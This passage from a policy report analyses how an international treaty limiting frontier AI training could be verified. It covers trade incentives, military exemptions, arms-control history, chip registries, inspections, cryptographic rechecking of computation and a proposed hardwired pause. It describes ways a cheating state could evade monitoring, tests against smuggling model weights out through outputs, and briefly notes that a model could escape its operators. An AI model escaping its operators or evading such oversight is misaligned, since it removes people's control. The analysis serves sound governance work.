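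Losses from reduced trade may also be small compared with what a government expects to gain from AI. Suppose trade restrictions cost an outsider 2 per cent of its national income every year, which would be severe. Over five years, it would lose a tenth of one year's income. If the government believed that unrestricted AI would raise economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 5, it would expect to gain 46 per cent of a year's income over the same period, and more after that. The government might be quite wrong, but the restrictions would still have to outweigh the gain it expects. Trade losses also build up over years, whereas a country could complete a breakout in months.

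Software crosses borders easily. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A company in a country outside the treaty can sell access to the model over the internet without shipping anything. Parties could order their banks to block the payments, but that would not stop a developer who gave the model away.

Customs officers would find it especially hard to identify goods made with the help of forbidden AI. The Montreal Protocol's parties decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. A drug or car part designed by a forbidden model would be at least as hard to recognise.

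Trade rules work better against commercial cheating than military cheating, because a company usually has to offer a product to customers to earn money from it, and regulators can buy and test that product. But a careful cheat would keep the forbidden model in-house and use it to write software or train a smaller model that the treaty allows, then sell the software or the smaller model. Regulators could ask sellers to document the data and models used to make each product, though they would need a way to check the answers.

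### Sharing chips and models

Governments can also reward countries for joining the treaty. Scholefield and her co-authors consider trade and the sharing of AI resources and technology more promising rewards than joint research. Sharing would mainly attract countries with no frontier AI developers. The leading countries may agree to share because it brings their companies new customers.

Rewards deter cheating less than they seem to. In the two-country game, adding half a point to the treaty's value cut the required chance of detection from one third to one sixth, but only because the cheat didn't receive the extra half point. If every party in good standing receives shared chips and models, an undetected cheat receives them too. This raises the value of undetected cheating from 4 to 4.5, so inspectors have to catch 29 per cent of violations in time. Fining a caught cheat half a point instead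 would have the same effect.

Sharing benefits no longer deters cheating if the cheat can keep them after the treaty collapses. The value of the resumed race then also rises by half a point, and the required chance of detection returns to one third, the same as without sharing. Chips delivered to a country have this drawback unless they can run only approved models. Access to chips and models in another country's data centres is safer because the host can end it within minutes, but some recipients will regard this as dependence.

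Countries that share give up some of their lead and may strengthen a rival. The Montreal Protocol's fund could calculate what it owed because a factory that changes chemicals has a bill for new equipment. There is no comparable bill for a model that a country never built, so countries would have to bargain over payments under an AI treaty.

### Keeping existing products on sale

Exemptions reduce what companies lose by complying. Barten's original proposal exempted narrow AI, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. With such exemptions, Anthropic could continue to serve its current customers, and the hospitals and software firms that depend on AI would have less reason to oppose the treaty. Exemptions mostly deter cheating by established companies with large sales. They offer little to a start-up whose business depends on building something better,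 or to shareholders who have paid for expected growth.

Allowing narrow systems and existing products would make the treaty harder to police. Developers would call as many systems as possible narrow, and a drug-discovery system may have a general language model inside it. Existing products also need data centres. Anthropic says that its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, use more computing power than its other products, so demand for chips could grow even while training was halted. Those chips would be available for training if the treaty collapsed, or if a company secretly diverted some of them.

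The Montreal Protocol limited its exemptions by making countries apply for them. After the ban on CFCs took effect in richer countries, manufacturers still needed small amounts for asthma inhalers. Governments had to request specific quantities for specific years, and the other parties had to approve them. An AI treaty could require similar approval for new general-purpose products but not existing ones, though its parties would have to make decisions much more often than once a year.

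## Reducing the military gain from cheating

Unlike most companies, an army can benefit from a forbidden model without selling anything. It can keep the model inside its own networks and use it to plan operations or look for flaws in a rival's software. The government itself is then cheating, and national licences and fines would not restrain it. A government may also cheat because it fears losing its security if a rival gets ahead, and money cannot make up for that loss.

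The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Even a short lead might be enough, because capable AI could help its owner build better AI and pull further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but points out that the fear of it is dangerous even if mistaken. A government that feared for its country's survival might break a treaty as insurance.

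### Whether to exempt military AI

The Observatory's treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Existing AI law mostly leaves military models out. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Exempting military models would make a treaty easier to sign, because inspectors would stay out of military sites.

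A military exemption would also give governments a legal way round the limits. Suppose a treaty forbids training above 10²⁵ FLOP except for military purposes. A government could order a much larger model from one of its AI companies under a defence contract and have it trained in an army data centre. The company's engineers would learn how to build such a model, and the company might use the model's output to train a smaller civilian one. None of this would break the treaty, so a reciprocity condition triggered by a breach would not free the other parties to respond.

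AI companies and the armed forces already work together. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Rivals who see a board-game program that way are unlikely to trust a label that marks a data centre as civilian.

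Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. Under the standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have had to negotiate special arrangements with the agency so that others can be sure the fuel does not end up in bombs.

A narrower exemption would be safer. The treaty could limit every large training run, including military ones, and let armed forces use any model trained within those limits. This would also address loss of control, since a model trained for an army could escape its operators just as easily as one trained for civilian use.

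### Inspections that reveal too much

Generals would object that foreign inspectors may also be spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are so rare, they say, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Governments refuse such access because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find targets and weaknesses.

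In this model, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. An agreement must let the watching state see enough to make secret arming unattractive, but not so much that it would do better to abandon the agreement and exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by winning the arms race.

The two-country game used earlier is simpler than their model but can illustrate the idea. Suppose drafters can set inspectors' access anywhere from 0 to 10. With no access, intelligence services catch 10 per cent of violations in time, and each point of access adds 8 percentage points. Openly abandoning the treaty with no access is worth only 1 to the inspecting country, because the race resumes, but each point of access adds 0.5 to that value. Keeping the treaty is worth 3, so the inspecting country prefers to abandon it if access exceeds 4.

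If the prize for winning alone is 4, inspectors must catch more than a third of violations, which takes access of about 2.9. A treaty with access between 3 and 4 would therefore work. If the prize is 10, they must catch more than 78 per cent, which takes access of about 8.5, and no level of access meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that a state can arm only a little before the other can react. An AI project that could go from nothing to breakout between two inspections would not fit that assumption.

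Iraq shows how the problem can make an innocent country look guilty. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

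Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, and later realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American officials found a way to monitor a Soviet factory with a sensor. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without exposing the design of permitted missiles.

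### Technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widespread they are in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

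| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since about 1970: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accept this because inspectors learn little there about their tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons fall in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to these weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair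 it can also wreck it, and the Reagan administration thought inspections close enough to tell the difference would expose too many other secrets.

Data centres look like another case for the dead zone. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that selects targets. A satellite can photograph the building and its power lines but cannot see what the chips are computing. Inspectors inside might see valuable models, customers' data and the work of intelligence agencies. They would learn little about where to aim a missile, because the largest sites are hard to hide, but details of the power supply, cooling and security would help a government that wanted to sabotage a rival's project. (Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study. They think most of the technologies they excluded would fall into the dead zone, though they add that states had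 little to gain from limiting them.)

Covering military AI makes half of this problem easier. If the same limit applies to everybody, inspectors only have to check whether a training run is too large, not whether it is military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option in the 1920s and 1930s, when governments could not limit military vehicles because factories could switch to making them so quickly. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easy to check but would have crippled the economy. A limit on the largest training runs would do much less economic harm, since most AI could continue as before.

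The other half, exposure, depends on what else is in the building with the chips. A government could keep its large training runs in separate data centres, away from intelligence and weapons work, and open only those to full inspection. But it would still have to show that its closed military sites were not training forbidden models. Coe and Vaynman defend the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran for leaving out military bases, arguing that better access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. Bomb-makers on a base would still have needed uranium or plutonium from large plants that inspectors were watching. A military data centre with enough chips could complete a forbidden run by itself, so exempting it from inspection would leave a much larger gap.

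### Naval ratios and the escalator clause

The naval treaties between the world wars managed without inspectors. In the first, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), five powers limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons. The three largest powers also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters.

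Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers were enough to monitor these limits, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The treaty also barred the parties from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for small guns.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships. The figures here combine its limits, as given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with those for capital ships.

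| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

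France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships, so the other three worried that outsiders would build while they were bound. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, addressed this concern. If a party judged that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could exceed its own limits after telling the others by how much and why. It did not need proof or anyone's consent. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same category.

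Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States followed "very reluctantly", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* records that Japan announced it would keep an extra 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. The clause allowed increases only in the category that Britain had chosen, and the United States objected to the submarines. When the treaties expired at the end of the year, Japan invoked the clause again, this time for the submarines.

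By December 1936 Britain was also considering using the clause to keep five old cruisers. The navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, cited the "deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, 1936), a much looser reason than new ships built by a country outside the treaty. Even so, the clause did limited damage, because the parties used it for ageing ships in the treaty's last months and each increase had a stated size.

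Japan wanted the same upper limit on its fleet as Britain and the United States, and regarded its lower ratio as both an insult and a danger. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference on a replacement.

Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty, which kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and had its own escalator clause. According to Time, they heard in early 1938 that Japan was building 46,000-ton ships and asked whether this was true. Japan refused to say. In March the US State Department (1938) told its embassy in London that it wanted to invoke the clause, while conceding that there was no "completely convincing evidence". That June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which was more than Britain had wanted, according to Hansard (1938). Foreign governments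 had learned of Japan's new battleships but badly underestimated their size, which turned out to exceed 60,000 tons.

An AI treaty could copy the measured release. If an outsider trained a model at three times the ceiling, the parties could raise the ceiling by the same factor and keep the rest of the treaty. But drafters would have to decide how much evidence to require first. Any government could use a rumour as an excuse to raise the ceiling if the treaty required no evidence. If it required proof, a secretive outsider could leave the parties stuck below a limit that it had already passed.

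### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records, yet it broke the convention with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Part of the programme operated under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Plants for growing bacteria look much the same whether they serve weapons or medicine, and the convention permits work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so almost everything an outsider could see had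 an innocent explanation.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit. Firm evidence about the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

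Russia, Britain and the United States then arranged to visit one another's biological sites. They visited non-military sites, but Russia's military laboratories stayed closed. Countries also spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It said the inspections would catch few cheats and expose its biological defences and its companies' secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

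This failure was less dangerous for the other powers than a similar one with AI would be. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Soviet cheating therefore did not win the Cold War or force the United States to restart its programme. If a country secretly built the most capable AI in the world, seventeen years would be far too long to wait for a defector to reveal it.

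### Making a military lead less valuable and less frightening

One remedy is to choose limits that preserve the balance of power, so that neither side loses by complying. The naval treaties did this openly with ratios, and Japan resented having 60 per cent of the American allowance. An AI treaty that fixed national computing capacity at current shares would give China about a fifth of what the United States had, and China would probably find that harder to accept. Setting the same ceiling on each training run in every country would be easier to defend. The United States would still have more chips to run the permitted models, so China might ask for something in return, as Japan did with the Pacific fortifications.

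Another way to reduce the gain is to leave defensive work unrestricted, such as finding and repairing flaws in a country's own software. If permitted models made power grids and military networks harder to attack, a forbidden model would bring less military advantage. In the earlier game, reducing the prize for winning alone from 10 to 6 cuts the share of violations that inspectors must catch from 78 to 60 per cent. But the biological convention shows how easily governments can hide an offensive programme behind defensive research, and a model that finds flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Drafters should therefore exempt defensive uses of permitted models but keep the training limit the same for all.

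Governments can also promise not to abuse a lead. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They argue that doing so would protect the United States from a preventive war, and so would not be an undue concession. One method, which they call "tying hands", is to make a promise that would be damaging to break later, for example by giving it publicly so that the leader's reputation is at stake. They also consider measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI model behaves.

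Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in such promises. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that has since become vastly more powerful. Leaders also change, so a sincere promise from one president is little evidence of what the next will do, and power may change the person who holds it. (Jane Vaynman's new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that this kind of political uncertainty can also make arms control possible.) Patell and Guest therefore prefer, where possible, what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. Some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

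They conclude that reassuring a rival is hard if it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if it is unsure. A treaty would help to create that doubt, and assurances would in turn help the treaty when governments race mainly out of fear. In the earlier case where mutual restraint was worth 3 and winning alone 2.9, a country had to be 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. If credible assurances raised the value of being left behind from 0 to 0.8, it would need to be only 67 per cent sure. Assurances would do much less to restrain a government that wanted to dominate others.

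### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on human control of military AI dates from their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The fullest account comes from Bessent's television interview, in which Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's reported words do not mention military decisions, so they do not make up for the lack of a written agreement. A narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, is better evidenced because both governments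 included it in their published accounts.

Bessent also did not define a "major" action or say what involvement means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that a human who has to think about each recommendation slows those decisions down.

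A rule of this kind could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it limits only how armed forces use AI, not what anyone may build. Either country could train a model of any size, use it to find weaknesses in the other's defences, and still comply by having an officer approve the attack. Inspectors could not tell from outside whether the officer had weighed the decision or simply pressed a button. In a war, either side could change its software to skip the officer's approval, long before the other found out.

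## Checking declared chips and data centres

Inspectors can count chips and test what they are doing, but they cannot see whether an officer has weighed a decision. Most proposals for checking a limit on training follow roughly the same order. The parties register AI chips as they leave the factory, declare the data centres that hold them, and open those sites to inspectors. The last and hardest step is to show what the chips are computing.

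| Step | What inspectors learn | What the host reveals | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | How many exist and who owns them | Sales, shipments and disposals | Company and customs records exist, but no international registry |
| Declare sites | Where the chips run and for what purpose | Locations, chip counts, power use, broad uses | Needs auditors, but no new technology |
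| Inspect sites | Whether the declared chips are there | Access to the machine halls | Needs trained inspectors, but no new technology |
| Confirm the computing | Whether chips are training a forbidden model | Sealed records of the work | Early tests only |

### Registering chips

A handful of factories make almost all high-end AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip before it is sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges this considerably easier than tracking chips that buyers already have. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven of them. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), also proposes a global registry of computing hardware. Only three of the eight include factory inspections.

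Factory checks matter most if the treaty relies on security features inside the chips, because a manufacturer could build in a flaw. Aarne and Petrie, whose proposed chips would report on their own use, want somebody other than the manufacturer to test them. They also suggest examining about one in a thousand finished devices in detail to see whether it matches the approved design. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, these checks would catch at least one 63 per cent of the time. With 10,000 altered devices, detection would be almost certain. Factories would also assign devices to customers at random, so a cheat could not arrange to buy its own altered batch.

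For older chips, the registry has to start from paperwork. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, points out in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that businesses declare equipment this expensive to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. These declarations should reveal most of the chips that companies bought legally, but will miss many of those smuggled into China.

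Software can help check that a registered chip is still where its owner says it is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location partly from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would build tracking technology into chips, according to the newsletter AI Central.

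### Declaring and visiting data centres

A declaration would list each site's chips, power supply and network, and could also include what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent on research to make its models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. They would cap the research share at 15 per cent.

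Inspectors can test disclosures like these. If a data centre is said to serve customers, it should have customer bills and internet traffic to match. Inspectors can also check its electricity use, because each AI chip draws about as much power as an average American home.

Inspectors would have to visit in person at first. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that checking how existing chips are used requires physical access to them, while remote checks could be enough for new chips designed to be monitored.

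AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This "Whole-Lab Inspection" relies on monitoring systems the companies already run, so it could start sooner than methods that need new hardware. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. But the host country would reveal almost everything a rival might want to steal, and a government running a forbidden project could keep it off the systems that inspectors read.

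### Routine and challenge inspections

Al Ramiah and her co-authors take the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, as one of their models. It provides for two very different kinds of inspection.

In routine inspections, inspectors visit sites that a country has declared and compare what they find with the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate carries out roughly 240 of these at industrial plants in a normal year. It gives 48 hours' notice at plants handling the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours at others.

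Challenge inspections are for suspected violations and can take place at any site in a party's territory, declared or not. Any party can request one, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, switch off screens and ask inspectors to pick a limited number of rooms at random.

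No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, whose declaration had gaps that the inspectorate spent years questioning. A government that accuses another may have to hint at how its spies learned of the site, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return.

An AI treaty could avoid this reluctance by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits that require no accusation. The New START nuclear treaty allowed up to 18 such inspections a year.

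The chemical convention's timetable would be too slow for AI, though. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Nerve agents leave traces that can survive five days of cleaning, but an operator can delete a training run in minutes. A surprise visit to a data centre would therefore be worth little unless the chips had already been keeping records that the host could not alter.

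### Telling training from ordinary use

Training keeps changing a model's weights, and thousands of chips training one model together have to keep exchanging those changes. Using a finished model, which researchers call *inference*, leaves the weights fixed. A server doing inference mainly takes in questions and sends out text.

Training a model across servers can require far more traffic than running one. A server that produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at two bytes each, sends out 20 kilobytes a second. A full set of changes to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, which would take 19 months to send at that rate, and a training run involves thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors who could cap the data leaving each server could therefore make large-scale training impractically slow without reading any of the data.

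Newer training methods weaken this check because they exchange far less data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. It also finds no published analysis of what cap would stop frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing. Some training also looks like ordinary use for most of its duration. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is inference, because the model attempts many tasks and training then adjusts it according to the results.

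### Rechecking samples of the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking the computation that chips perform. Each chip would regularly store a fingerprint, or hash, of the weights it was working on, which is a short code calculated from those weights. Anyone with the weights can reproduce the code, but nobody can work out the weights from the code. The developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce records that explained each one. The inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training to tell whether the records were genuine.

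The same idea can show that chips are doing only inference. The host stores a fingerprint of each batch of questions and answers as it is processed. Inspectors later choose batches at random, and the host feeds the originals into an isolated computer that both sides trust. That computer runs the declared model again and reports only whether the answers match, so the inspectors never see the questions, the answers or the weights. If 1 per cent of the recorded batches concealed forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time.

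Both sides have to trust the isolated computer, which is a problem if one of them built it. Aarne and Petrie describe a way round this for chips that could also work here. Each side supplies its own security processor, and the device locks unless the two processors give the same output.

Baker and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), with six layers of checks. One layer is security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, such as taps on network cables and electrical sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Because the layers are largely independent, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Many of the devices do not exist yet or still need serious testing.

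Rechecking is also technically difficult because even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they do their sums. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could hide data in them. In 2025 Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a rechecking method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The method was meant to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what was possible without checks, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

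That may still be too much for a treaty. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three measures, any one of which would persuade its author that checks on inference would substantially slow training with today's algorithms. Rechecking could reduce the room for hidden data to below 0.01 per cent, the host could account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, or the host could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that training could make no lasting progress. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today.

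Fithian agrees that the tools are unfinished but thinks the scale of frontier training makes up for much of that. He says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and a host could hardly disguise so much work. This is persuasive if the treaty forbids only models larger than today's, but Scher and his co-authors proposed a much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could reach that in a month. That is 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre, so inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the computing there and still miss the training run.

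### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would depend less on watching what chips compute. It would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations needed for training and could run only approved models. As these became available, countries would phase out the old chips, which inspectors would monitor in the meantime. One of the researchers stresses in a Fortune article that inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if somebody stole or smuggled them (Krueger, 2026, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*).

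The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Mint that even ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its chip-printing machines. They think a pause could last a decade or more. People could still use existing AI models, and scientists might keep some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "preserves".

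Simple inference-only chips already exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built permanently into the silicon. Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published independent tests. The model has only 8 billion parameters, yet the chip is already close to the largest that standard equipment can print. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 such chips. The HC1 accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour after training, so a treaty would have to control those separately.

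Rapid AI progress has held such chips back commercially, because a model built into silicon may be outdated within months. Eichengreen and his co-authors point out that a pause would remove this problem. They also warn that it would give the owners of the approved models a privileged position, which governments would have to stop them from exploiting.

Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Even if that is right, the remainder could matter. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. These would be fairly harmless if scattered among many owners, but less so if one government collected them all. On Fithian's figures, Astra took about 500,000 chip-months (100,000 chips for five months), and 20,000 equally fast chips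 would take 25 months to match that.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a project that began two years into the pause would need less than three months. After ten years, nine chips could do the job in a month. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have been. They might, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and his co-authors say the pause's length depends on this slowdown.

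Stopping chip production would still remove one important source of danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a secret project could catch up faster the longer the pause lasted. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years. Gan finds that neither side could eventually afford enough monitoring to deter the other. In his main example, cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. That figure depends on the payoffs and costs he assumed, but any treaty that limits training while chip production continues will have this problem.

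The greatest weakness of the hardwired pause is the transition to new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. During those years, the parties would depend on the same unfinished methods for checking existing chips. The researchers also assume that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part.

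### Gains that chip checks miss

Chip checks do not slow research on better algorithms, so the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors would restrict that research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a durable halt would also cover data. The hardwired pause directly covers only compute.

A developer can also get more capability from a model after training it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training, if it reasoned for longer or tried each question many times. The limits on training compute that the paper reviews impose no duties on inference. Inference-only chips would not prevent this either, since they would make it cheaper to run an approved model for longer. Drafters could limit how much computing power a single task may use, but inspectors would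 then need to know how users were combining answers from separate tasks.

Further training after the main run is harder to catch because it can take few chips. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a cheat would have to compromise many chips to break rules on developing frontier models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra training. Anyone who already has a powerful model's weights could fine-tune it on equipment too small for a registry to cover.

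## Finding hidden projects in time

A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably put the chips at an undeclared site, away from the data centres that inspectors visit. The other parties would have to find them before breakout, because the prospect of being caught after gaining a decisive lead would not deter a government from cheating.

### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

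Breakout time is how long a country would need to go from compliance to breakout. The idea shaped the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, where it meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that time at two to three months. They wanted it to be at least a year, so that they could discover a violation, confirm it and respond.

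The negotiators worked backwards from that target. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It agreed to keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of at most 3.67 per cent. The purity limit was important because uranium at 20 per cent has already had roughly nine tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach the 90 per cent or so that bomb-makers want. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up its centrifuges and its stock again, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

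The International Atomic Energy Agency times its inspections by similar reasoning. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country could soon turn either into a bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, it allows a year.

### Setting AI limits by breakout time

Drafters of an AI treaty could start from a target too. As well as asking which models are dangerous, they would estimate how long a skilled team would need to build a dangerous one from the models and chips the treaty permits, and set the limits to keep that time above a minimum. Because forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain, they might aim for three years to be fairly sure of getting at least one year.

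This would let the parties trade one limit against another. A project with half as many chips takes about twice as long, so the parties could permit stronger models if they also lowered the limit on chip stocks. If somebody published a training method that halved the compute needed, the parties would have to tighten one of the limits to keep the same breakout time.

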